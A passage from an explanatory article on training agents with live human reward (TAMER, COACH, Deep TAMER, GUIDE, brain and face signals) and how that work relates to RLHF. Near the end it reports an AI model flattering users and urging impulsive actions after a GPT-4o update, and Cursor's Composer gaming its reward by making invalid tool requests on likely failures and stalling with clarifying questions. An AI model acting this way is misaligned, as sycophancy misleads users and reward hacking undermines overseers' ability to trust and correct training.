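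A TAMER trainer can avoid this by always pressing the button the same number of times for equally good behaviour, or by giving no feedback, which leaves the predictions unchanged. But people in Ho and colleagues' experiments gave smaller rewards for correct steps as their dog improved. If they trained a TAMER agent the same way, the shrinking rewards could gradually undo what the earlier ones had taught.

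## How far have deep neural networks carried live training?

The TurtleBot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained with COACH relied on hand-designed measurements of two objects, so someone would have to write new ones for a task with other objects. Deep neural networks can learn useful measurements from raw pixels, but they usually need a lot of data. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) point out that deep reinforcement learning methods of the time needed tens of millions of video frames to learn to play Atari games well. The human trainers in their study sent only about 1,000 signals in a 15-minute session.

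Deep TAMER and Deep COACH, the version of COACH that learns from pixels, can learn from so little feedback because they learn to compress images before live training starts and use each of the trainer's signals many times.

### Compressing the image beforehand

Deep TAMER's input is the two latest screens of a video game, or 51,200 numbers. Before live training starts, the program trains an *autoencoder*, which is a pair of networks. The encoder, f, compresses the input s to 100 numbers, and the decoder, g, tries to redraw the screens from those numbers. Training reduces the average of

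‖s − g(f(s))‖²

over screens collected while the agent acts at random, so no person has to label anything. The program then drops the decoder and stops changing the encoder. The 100 numbers go into a small network with two layers of 16 units, which predicts the trainer's reward for each of four actions. The encoder has 76,035 adjustable numbers and the small network has about 2,000. The trainer's signals only have to set those 2,000.

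Deep COACH does the same with 10,000 images from the game Minecraft, except that its small network outputs the probability of each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* argues for keeping the encoder fixed during training so that it can serve several tasks in the same environment without being damaged by learning any one of them.

The autoencoder in this approach keeps whatever helps it redraw the image, whether or not it matters for the task, so it could lose a small but important object. It also learns only from scenes that an agent reaches by acting at random, which may not include the later stages of a difficult task.

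### Using each signal many times

The original TAMER agent learned from each signal once. Deep TAMER stores every signal in a *replay buffer*, together with the actions it might refer to, and keeps coming back to it. The program assumes that a trainer responds between 0.2 and 4 seconds after an action. The agent acts about 20 times per second, so one signal can apply to some 76 actions. For each of them, the program tries to reduce

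w × [Ĥ(s,a) − h]²

where h is the signal, Ĥ(s,a) is the predicted reward and w is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action.

Trainers sent a signal about every 25 steps, and each new signal caused an immediate update. The program also learned from a batch of stored signals every 10 steps. In 100 steps, it made about four updates from new signals and ten from stored ones.

Replay works only if an old signal still means what it did when the trainer sent it. The original TAMER gave recent signals more weight in case the trainer's standards changed. Apart from the immediate update, Deep TAMER gives praise from the first minute as much weight as praise from the fourteenth.

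### Why is replay harder for COACH?

COACH assumes that feedback depends on the agent's current policy. Stored feedback was given on an older policy, so it can be out of date even if the trainer's standards have not changed.

Deep COACH stores windows of up to ten steps, each ending with a signal from the trainer. It also records how probable each action was at the time. When it replays a window, it multiplies each step's contribution by

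π_now(s,a) / π_then(s,a)

This is a standard correction called *importance sampling*. It accounts for the old policy having chosen the stored actions at different rates than the current policy would. If the learner now takes an action half as often in the same situation, the stored example counts half as much.

But the ratio doesn't correct the judgement itself. Early in training, the virtual dog on the grid stepped right 80% of the time, and up or left 10% of the time each. Suppose it now steps up 96% of the time, and right or left 2% each. A trainer whose feedback equalled the advantage would have left these signals in the buffer:

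| Step | Feedback at the time | Ratio | Correct feedback now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5.4 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Up | 6.8 | 9.6 | 0.2 |

The correction reduces the old praise for stepping left to a fifth, but the agent is still praised for a step the trainer would now disapprove of. It also multiplies the old praise for stepping up almost tenfold, although stepping up is now hardly an improvement. Only new feedback from the trainer could correct either value.

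Deep COACH also gives the agent a strong bonus for keeping the probabilities of its actions close to equal, mainly so that a few signals can change what the agent does. The original COACH, which had no such bonus, sometimes settled on one action so firmly that no amount of feedback could shift it. The bonus should also keep the ratios close to 1, because the probabilities never move very far.

A Deep COACH agent always takes its most probable action, because the researchers found that people struggle to judge a random mixture. The trainer therefore sees the chosen action but not the probabilities behind it. If the probability of turning left drops from 34% to 32% and that of walking forward rises from 33% to 35%, the agent switches from turning left to walking forward, even though the ratios barely move. The researchers acknowledge that the theory behind the correction requires random choices,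 so the case for their version of replay rests on how well it worked.

### Bowling and a room in Minecraft

| | Deep TAMER | Deep COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Atari Bowling | Walking to a gold block, and patrolling the edge of a room |
| Trainers | 9 | 2, both authors of the paper |
| Training time | 15 minutes, after 10 minutes of practice | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Signals per session | About 1,000 | Fewer than 100 |
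| Compared with | TAMER with 5 trainers, two deep reinforcement learning methods, human players | COACH and Deep TAMER |

After about 7 minutes of training, the average Deep TAMER agent scored more than the trainers had when they played Bowling themselves. After 15 minutes, it also beat a professional game tester. TAMER without the deep network learned nothing useful from the same screens. Neither did Double DQN and A3C, which learned from the game's own score, in the same 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues note that several methods of this kind produced agents that scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 even after days of training.

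Six of the nine trainers trained an agent that played better than they did, which supports the claim that people can teach what they cannot do well themselves. The trainers' scores were fairly easy to beat, though, because each came from two games that also served as an introduction to Bowling. The game also suits this kind of teaching, since anyone can see how many pins fell.

Some of Bowling's difficulty may also come from the Atari version's design, in which the agent acts 20 times per second and the score arrives long after the decisions that produced it. *GUIDE* later used a modified version in which the agent decides once per roll where to start the ball and when and where to steer it. In that version, ordinary reinforcement learning did almost as well as agents with a human trainer.

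In the first Minecraft task, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the gold block consistently within a few attempts. The original COACH, which used the same compressed images without the extra layers, sometimes failed to reach it. In the patrol task, Deep COACH learned to walk clockwise round the room, while Deep TAMER stopped frequently. Because Deep TAMER applied each feedback signal to several recent actions, praise and criticism for left and right turns got mixed together, and the agent could get stuck switching between the two.

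Both agents sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH usually recovered after a few more updates, but some Deep TAMER agents never did. This matches what MacGlashan and colleagues saw on their robot. The evidence is limited, though, because the patrol results come from three runs per method and the two trainers knew how each algorithm worked. The researchers say they wanted to show what the approach could do and had not tested whether most users would succeed.

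### Continuous feedback and a stand-in for the trainer

*GUIDE* tested live training on 50 adults who had no previous knowledge of the tasks or algorithms. They rated the agent between −1 and 1 at every step by moving a mouse pointer over a window instead of pressing buttons. They trained agents to play Bowling, find treasure in a maze, and catch a fleeing opponent. In the last two tasks, the agent saw only images of the areas it had explored.

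Each person gave feedback for 10 minutes per task while a neural network learned to predict their ratings. The network then replaced the person for another 10 minutes, much like the trainer's model in TAMER+RL. With the trainer's ratings added to the task's own reward, agents in the two maze tasks had success rates up to 30% higher than those trained by the same algorithm without a trainer. The improvement was largest for the 15 people who had scored highest on tests of reflexes and spatial reasoning.

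The average GUIDE agent also beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. But Deep TAMER learned only from the person's feedback, while the GUIDE agent also received 10 points for finding the treasure or catching the opponent, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead came from the continuous ratings.

GUIDE uses a discount factor of 0.99, a value that made many agents in the frog maze avoid the goal. Its two maze tasks partly protect against this by subtracting 1 point per step. If the system adds ratings of at most 1 without rescaling them, no step before the end can earn more than 0, so an agent can't gain reward by wandering.

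Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the recordings from these 50 people to build a better stand-in. They found that people often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times, especially in the two maze tasks. They attribute this to changing expectations, but late or careless mouse movements would also produce this pattern.

Their solution is to compare ratings only within five seconds of each other. A trainer might rate two pieces of behaviour 0.6 and 0.4, then become stricter and rate the same two 0.1 and −0.1. A network that predicts ratings has to reconcile 0.6 with 0.1, but the order is the same both times. Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which give 45 comparisons. Ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as equal. The short window also makes out-of-date feedback less of a problem, since the learner's policy changes little in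 five seconds.

With recordings from the 15 people with the highest test scores, stand-ins built from comparisons led to better agents than GUIDE's in all three tasks. With recordings from all 50 people, the resulting agents were slightly worse than GUIDE's at finding treasure. Ji and Chen then had all 50 stand-ins vote on each comparison and trained new stand-ins on the results. These led to the best agents in every condition, and in the two maze tasks they beat a reward function written by experts, which *GUIDE* had treated as an upper limit.

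The gain appeared while the agents practised without a person, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other tasks. But the votes in each maze task drew on feedback from 50 people, which took more than eight hours of human time in total. That may be reasonable for an agent that will serve many people, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to teach a robot something personal.

### Is more feedback better feedback?

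Continuous ratings give a learner far more numbers than button presses do, but each number may carry less information. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) asked 44 people to sort crates in virtual reality while a robot moved around them. One group could rate the robot's distance from others with a thumbs up or down whenever they liked, while the other group had to respond to regular prompts. The session lasted at most 15 minutes, and the robot did not learn from the ratings.

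People who were prompted for ratings gave about nine each, 93% of them positive. People who chose when to rate gave about five each, 78% of them positive, and their ratings were a much closer match to how safe they later said they had felt. A prompt can arrive when nothing is wrong, while someone who chooses when to rate can respond just after the robot comes too close.

The prompts also appeared just after the robot had delivered a crate, which may have encouraged approval. An automatic stop prevented collisions, so the distance was always "sufficient" in a sense, regardless of how people felt about it. The result is a reason to be careful with scheduled feedback, but it does not show that an agent would learn better from fewer, voluntary signals.

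### Reading feedback from faces and brains

Some researchers have tried to let trainers give feedback without pressing keys. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) filmed visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam while they trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. The agent learned only from key presses, because reading faces accurately in real time in a museum was too difficult, but the researchers told some visitors that it would also learn from their expressions.

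Afterwards, the researchers used recordings of 498 people to train a network that predicted key presses from faces. In a simulation, an agent could learn from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who believed their expressions counted, because those visitors exaggerated them. Exaggerating helps the agent, but it takes deliberate effort. An earlier method, face valuing, learned from expressions live, though its preliminary test involved a single, well-trained user.

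Brain signals would also suit people who cannot easily move or speak. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes a program that estimates from this response how likely it is that an observer saw an error, and turns the estimate into an extra reward for an agent that learns to handle objects. The results depended on how heavily the agent weighted this reward:

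| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | ± 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | ± 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | ± 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | ± 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | ± 0.32 |

The best weight raised the success rate by 0.15, much less than the spread, and the agent did worse with the highest weight than with no brain signal. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) reports the opposite trend, with the best results at a weight of 0.7, the highest of the three it discusses. The right weight probably depends on the task and on how reliably the program reads the signal, so a designer would have to tune it for each new setup.

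Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used a different measurement, tracking blood flow in the brain with infrared light. The paper builds on *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), which proposed estimating an agent's performance from such recordings. The recordings came from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot arm as it picked up and moved a cube. A program learned to tell from them whether the robot's actions were good, and a new simulated robot then used the program's estimates, without anyone giving live feedback.

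The estimates helped when they changed the robot's Q values directly, but made little or no difference when they changed its reward. Knox and Stone had found much the same with button presses in TAMER+RL. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the estimates, the benefit shrank, which suggests that the benefit came from the estimates.

But the labels of good and bad actions came from a nearly optimal policy, which the researchers assumed participants would agree with, so the program did not learn what the participants themselves thought of the robot. If someone preferred a slower, gentler movement, the program would count their reaction as noise. The experiment therefore shows that brain recordings contain some information about a robot's competence, but it does not yet give people a way to teach the robot their own preferences.

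### Simulated trainers and language models

Live experiments take time, and many researchers avoid them. *CueLearner* (2025) presents a method designed for human feedback, but programs supplied the feedback in most of its experiments because using people in so many runs would have been "impractical". A person trained the agent only in a final test on a real robot. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a review of preference-learning research from 2012 to 2024 found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested with people other than their authors. The paper's own study had eight participants, who rated recorded behaviour.

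Language models can also do some of a trainer's work. *A Survey On Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (2024) covers feedback from both people and language models, and cites systems such as Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward function as code. Ji and Chen mention other projects in which AI models, instead of people, choose between pieces of behaviour.

Writing a reward function or comparing recordings is a different job from reacting to a learner as it improves. A language model that took the live role wouldn't get bored or press a button late. But training an agent this way would show only how well it could learn from the model. Researchers would still have to check that people would have given similar feedback, as with any simulated trainer.

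### Are recent human studies larger?

Studies with people are still mostly small. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 papers from 2020 to 2025 on robots learning from various kinds of human feedback, and about half were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. TAMER remains in use, for example in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), which looks at how a robot's appearance relates to positive bias.

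The paper on GUIDE describes its 50 participants as the largest sample among related studies, and Ji and Chen repeat the claim. It is larger than most, but not the largest:

| Experiment | Year | People who trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER in Tetris | 2009 | 9 |
| TAMER in Mountain Car | 2009 | 19 |
| VI-TAMER in the continuing maze | 2013 | 107 |
| TAMER in the museum | 2015 | 561 |
| Deep TAMER | 2017 | 9 |
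| COACH on the TurtleBot | 2017 | 1 |
| Deep COACH | 2019 | 2 |
| GUIDE | 2024 | 50 |

Li and colleagues later used recordings from the museum experiment to study faces. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (2015) reports that 209 adults and 352 children took part in the experiment, and that agents learned to play successfully from both groups. GUIDE had more than five times as many trainers as Deep TAMER, but fewer than a tenth as many as the museum experiment.

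## What did reinforcement learning from human feedback take from this work?

A Deep TAMER agent learns from a few minutes of practice with a person watching. Many other deep reinforcement learning agents need hundreds or thousands of hours, and nobody can comment on all of that. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge less than 1% of an agent's practice. They trained a *reward model*, a function that predicts how people would judge behaviour, and used it to supply the rewards for all of the practice. Researchers later used the same approach to train chatbots, and it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

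### Choosing between short clips

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent practises, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, or marks them as equally good or impossible to compare.
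3. The reward model learns to predict these choices, which changes the rewards the agent practises with.

To predict a choice, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip. If D is the first clip's total minus the second's, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴰ)

If the predicted rewards total 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second. The probability is calculated with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, and chess ratings work in much the same way.

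The program usually fits three reward models to different random samples of the comparisons and averages their predictions. It shows people the pairs of clips on which those predictions differ most, although in some tasks this made the results worse. It also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then took three to five seconds per comparison. No task needed more than about five hours of human time:

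| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as learning from the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games, but often worse than learning from the true reward |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Learned in under an hour |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
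| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Learned, with some lapses when the background changed |

In ordinary Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback played better than one trained by a standard algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

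The results with real people are less certain than the others. Each comes from a single run, while those with simulated feedback average three to five. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robotics tasks, and the team trained the last three behaviours in the table themselves.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores. They didn't publish measurements of this, but they did run an experiment in which a program supplied either comparisons between clips or each clip's exact total reward. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, and neither was consistently better in Atari. Since the program's scores contained no human error, the advantage in robotics must come from how a network learns from the two kinds of data.

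The timing of the feedback mattered too. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Their judges still had to keep up with the agent's progress, though they didn't have to react within a second as a TAMER trainer does.

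### What did the 2017 researchers credit?

Christiano and colleagues write that their 2017 algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. People in those earlier studies compared whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips instead, so they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They credit their way of asking for feedback to a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, who had tested their method with simulated feedback.

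In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", Christiano and colleagues group TAMER, COACH and the prosthetic arm of Pilarski and colleagues separately, as experiments with real human feedback whose algorithms are less similar to their own. They object that with COACH and the arm, the agent learns only during episodes in which a trainer gives feedback, which would take far too much of the trainer's time in Atari games. They acknowledge that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in "much simpler settings where the desired policy can be learned relatively quickly".

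They therefore claimed only to have scaled up existing methods for learning a reward function from people, making them work with deep reinforcement learning and for much more complex behaviour.

Warnell and colleagues also distinguished Deep TAMER from the 2017 method when they presented it. The 2017 method needs a simulator in which the agent can take about 10 million steps while people give feedback. Deep TAMER needed only a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop, with no simulator during training.

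### TAMER and RLHF compared

| | TAMER | RLHF in 2017 | RLHF for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people judge | While the agent acts | Soon afterwards, from clips | Usually before the reinforcement learning stage |
| What they give | Approval or disapproval | A choice between two clips | A choice between answers, or a ranking |
| Whose judgements count | One trainer's | Those of one or several contractors | Those of many people, pooled |
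| What the model scores | One action | Each step of a clip | A whole answer |
| What the agent maximises | The next predicted reward | The sum of predicted rewards | The score of the current answer |

The clearest precedent in TAMER is the reward model. Knox and Stone had already fitted one to a person's judgements by supervised learning.

TAMER research also contains a precedent for the long-run objective. In their 2012 Mountain Car experiment, Knox and Stone had new agents learn from fixed models of earlier trainers' feedback. Chatbot training follows the same steps of collecting judgements, fitting a model to them, and optimising a policy against that model. But Knox and Stone were looking for what would go wrong, and the agents that gave the most weight to future reward failed.

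Reinforcement learning from human feedback took comparisons, clips and the selection of questions to ask from earlier work on learning from preferences. These comparisons also remove the positive bias seen in the TAMER experiments, because a person who chooses one clip has to turn down the other, even if they would have approved of both.

Comparisons between clips don't determine the overall level of reward. If the model adds 1 to every step's reward, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount and the predicted choice stays the same. In a task with an ending, that extra 1 could give an agent a reason never to finish. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero. They also removed variable endings, so an Atari agent experienced one continuous game. They removed the endings because these can give away information about the task, but Knox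 and Stone had used essentially the same method to deal with positive reward cycles in the frog maze.

### One score for a whole answer

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how the method moved from robots and games to text. In 2019, researchers asked people to pick the best of four texts written by a language model. The following year, a project on summaries asked people to choose between two at a time. By 2022, developers were using the approach to train general question-answering models and ChatGPT.

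The reward model for a chatbot reads a prompt and a complete answer and produces one number, r. For each pair of answers, training reduces

log(1 + eᵈ), where d = r(rejected) − r(chosen)

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to whole answers. (Lambert and colleagues print the two scores the other way round, which would train the model to prefer the rejected answer.)

A language model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens. During reinforcement learning, the reward model gives it a single score for the whole answer, at the last token. Lambert and colleagues report that developers set the discount factor to 1. With a factor of 0.99, the first token of a 500-token answer would get less than 1% of the credit for the score.

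The frog in the maze did very badly with a discount factor of 1, because it could collect praise at every step and had no reason to stop. A chatbot can't do this, because it gets only one score per answer, however long the answer is. A weaker version of the problem remains if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this length bias among the method's complications.

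The single score also leaves out the rest of the conversation. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that systems such as ChatGPT treat each reply as a separate problem, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. If we count a whole reply as one action, the chatbot follows TAMER's rule of maximizing immediate human reward.

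In both settings, this rule works only if people consider long-term effects. If a user's request is ambiguous, a clarifying question might lead to a better answer two turns later, but a rater who looks only at the current reply may prefer a confident guess.

### Do people's choices reveal reward or advantage?

The usual preference model assumes that people prefer the clip containing more reward. Knox and colleagues, who include both developers of TAMER, think this is rarely true. Suppose a person compares two clips from the dog's grid, one where the dog steps up from the start and one where it steps left. Neither step earns any task reward, so the usual model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. But stepping up begins the shorter route, so most people would probably prefer it.

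Knox and colleagues propose that people judge each step by how far it falls short of the best available one. This is the *optimal advantage*:

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

The stars mean that the dog acts in the best possible way from then on. With the earlier values, up scores 0 and left scores −1.4. Putting the difference into the same formula gives an 80% chance that the person prefers up. An earlier study, led by Knox in 2022, found that this model explained a set of human preferences better than the usual model and needed fewer comparisons.

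COACH's advantage depends on the learner's current behaviour, so the dog's step left can deserve praise early in training, even though it is always a mistake under the optimal advantage.

If people do choose this way, the function that RLHF calls a reward model has learned advantages instead of rewards. An agent could then skip reinforcement learning and take the action with the highest score, as a TAMER agent does. Treating the exact advantage as a reward would also be harmless. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so no loop can add up to a positive total, and the discount factor does not change which actions are best.

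A learned advantage is only approximate, however, and comparisons don't determine its overall level. If every score is slightly too high, some loops have positive totals, and the agent may keep repeating one and never finish. The agent may also end a task it should continue if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the scores in 1,080 runs on small grids. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the total score of the most rewarding loop predicted which approach would do better.

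Extending the clips past the end of the task with steps that had a reward of 0 brought the scores closer to the right level but didn't fully correct them. A program that followed the advantage model generated all the preferences in these runs, so the experiment shows what would happen if people chose this way, but it doesn't show whether they do.

For chatbots, the proposal changes the explanation of RLHF but not the method. If a reply's score is its advantage, the rater has already taken later turns into account, so developers don't need to justify ignoring them. Knox and colleagues didn't test this on a language model. Their argument makes RLHF more coherent in theory, but whether raters look ahead in a conversation is still an open empirical question.

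### Would RLHF have come without TAMER?

Knox and Stone described a learned model of human reward in 2008, nine years before Christiano and colleagues' experiments with video clips. Christiano and colleagues cite three later works by Knox, two of them written with Stone, and recognise that TAMER learns a reward function. On one reading of the record, RLHF took the central idea of learning a reward function from this work and combined it with an easier question for people, a larger network for the agent, and far more practice.

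But the same discussion of related work also suggests that someone could have arrived at RLHF without knowing about TAMER, by combining other existing ideas with deep learning. Christiano and colleagues write that they followed Akrour's basic approach and Wilson's way of asking for feedback, and researchers had been inferring reward functions from demonstrations since at least 2000. The 2017 paper doesn't address whether Akrour or Wilson had drawn on TAMER.

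There is much less reason to think that reinforcement learning from human feedback drew on COACH. COACH first appeared in January 2017, only five months before the clip experiments. Its main idea, that feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving, is also absent from a standard reward model, which gives the same behaviour the same score regardless of which learner produced it.

Later accounts of RLHF don't settle whether TAMER and COACH influenced it. Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF's intellectual history to *The Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 and mention neither TAMER nor COACH. This is weak evidence against TAMER's influence, because their reference list also omits the Akrour and Wilson papers that the 2017 team credited directly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the 2008 TAMER paper.

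A citation shows that researchers knew about a work by the time they finished writing, but not that they got an idea from it. They may have found the work after having the idea, or cited it at a reviewer's request. A missing citation doesn't prove independence either, because ideas also spread through talks and conversations. Early drafts or the researchers' own recollections would be better evidence, though even these couldn't establish what would have happened if TAMER had never existed.

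The evidence supports calling TAMER a precedent that the 2017 team knew about, but not the source of RLHF. The work on preferences already contained most of the components of RLHF, which would probably have developed in a similar form without TAMER.

### Learning from users of a live product

Chatbot developers usually pay people to compare answers, but some also train on users' reactions. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, much as a TAMER trainer pressed one of two buttons.

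OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that added this data as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI believes the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the behaviour worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company doesn't say how much each change contributed.

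Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users' reaction. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who has just received pleasant advice often can't know yet whether it was good. Unlike most trainers in the TAMER experiments, the user also may not be trying to teach the model anything.

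Cursor, a code editor, has gone further in training on live reactions. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

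0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The update for Cursor's Tab has the same basic form as COACH's, with the user's response in place of the trainer's signal. Both use a standard policy-gradient formula, so the similarity doesn't mean that Cursor borrowed from COACH. The formula requires data from the current policy, so Cursor gives users a new version of Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, and collects their responses within two hours.

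According to Cursor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, a Cursor model for longer coding tasks. Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error.

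Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. TAMER also skips its update when it receives no feedback, but a TAMER agent gains nothing from this because it doesn't plan how to avoid feedback.

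Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. A person training one agent could have seen it stalling and given it negative feedback. Cursor's engineers found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward function.

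## Why did training by live human reward stay small?

Cursor's Tab model learns from programmers who make over 400 million requests a day. Training in which a person watches an agent and rewards it as it acts has never come close to that scale. The main experiments had about a thousand trainers between them:

| Experiment | Trainers | Time per trainer | Task | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
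| Cobot (2000) | 254 | Whenever they liked, over five months | Conversation in a text-only world | No |
| Sophie's Kitchen (2006) | 18 | One session of any length | Baking a cake | No |
| TAMER in Tetris (2009) | 9 | About 15 minutes planned, after two practice runs | Tetris | No |
| TAMER in Mountain Car (2009) | 19 | 60 trips to the goal | Driving up a hill | No |
| TAMER on Nexi (2013) | 1 | 5 to 27 minutes per behaviour | Moving in relation to an object | Yes |
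| VI-TAMER in the continuing maze (2013) | 107 | Up to 4 minutes, plus practice | Finding water | No |
| TAMER in the museum (2015) | 561 | Up to 15 minutes | Super Mario | No |
| COACH on the TurtleBot (2017) | 1 | Under 2 minutes per behaviour | Responding to a ball and a cylinder | Yes |
| Deep TAMER (2017) | 9 | 15 minutes, after 10 of practice | Bowling | No |
| Deep COACH (2019) | 2 | 10 to 15 minutes per session | Walking and patrolling in Minecraft | No |
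| GUIDE (2024) | 50 | 10 minutes per task | Bowling and two maze games | No |

More than half of these people were visitors to one science museum. Only two of the thousand trained a physical robot, and both were researchers who had worked on the algorithm they used.

The table leaves out some studies, such as one mentioned by Li and colleagues in which Suay and Chernova trained a real robot with human reward alone. But the literature is small too. Najar and Chetouani list 24 papers on evaluative feedback from 1994 to 2020, five of them by Knox and Stone. Their list omits some papers, including Deep TAMER, but even twice as many papers would average fewer than two a year.

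Most of the experiments took place on a screen, although the aim was usually to teach robots. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that robots will not have much impact on people's lives unless non-programmers can customise them. When they looked for an algorithm to compare with COACH on their TurtleBot, TAMER was the only one of its kind they knew had worked on a similar robot. Kaufmann et al. (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace many basic techniques to control and robotics, although recent work has concentrated on language models.

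### Was human time too scarce?

The clip-comparison method of 2017 needed about 10 million steps of practice. If an agent makes 15 decisions a second, a person would need about 185 hours, or 23 eight-hour working days, to watch them all. A shortage of human time would therefore keep sessions short and limit live training to tasks that an agent can learn in minutes. Nearly every row in the table fits this description.

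People also run out of patience. Chernova and Thomaz list this and inconsistent input among the problems that standard machine learning methods were not designed to handle.

However, one purpose of live training is to make those 10 million decisions unnecessary. Before the museum experiment, one of the researchers trained Mario ten times with TAMER. On average, the agent reached a score of 120 after 12 attempts. A standard Sarsa agent had needed about 500 attempts to do as well, and a more elaborate version about 50. (The more elaborate version went on to reach 149 after 300 attempts, which is almost the best possible score.)

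The total number of hours was not prohibitive either. Watching 10 million decisions takes 185 hours, and the museum's 561 visitors could train for up to 15 minutes each, or about 140 hours in all. Robot developers have since used far more human time. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model that learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and even 10,000 hours would be 54 times as long as 185.

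The demonstrations all went into one model, though, while the hours of training at the museum were split among 561 agents that each started from scratch. A shortage of time explains why one person trains one agent only briefly, but not why researchers so rarely combined the hours of many people.

### Does live feedback go out of date?

One obstacle to combining feedback is that people judge an action partly by how the learner has been behaving. In the dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, three groups each saw the dog behave differently, then gave different feedback on the same step to the left.

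Suppose a designer trained a new dog on the average feedback from the three groups, weighted equally, which is −6.4. The dog would learn that stepping left is a mild mistake. But if it currently walks straight through the green squares, stepping left is an improvement, and people who had watched a dog do that mostly praised the step left.

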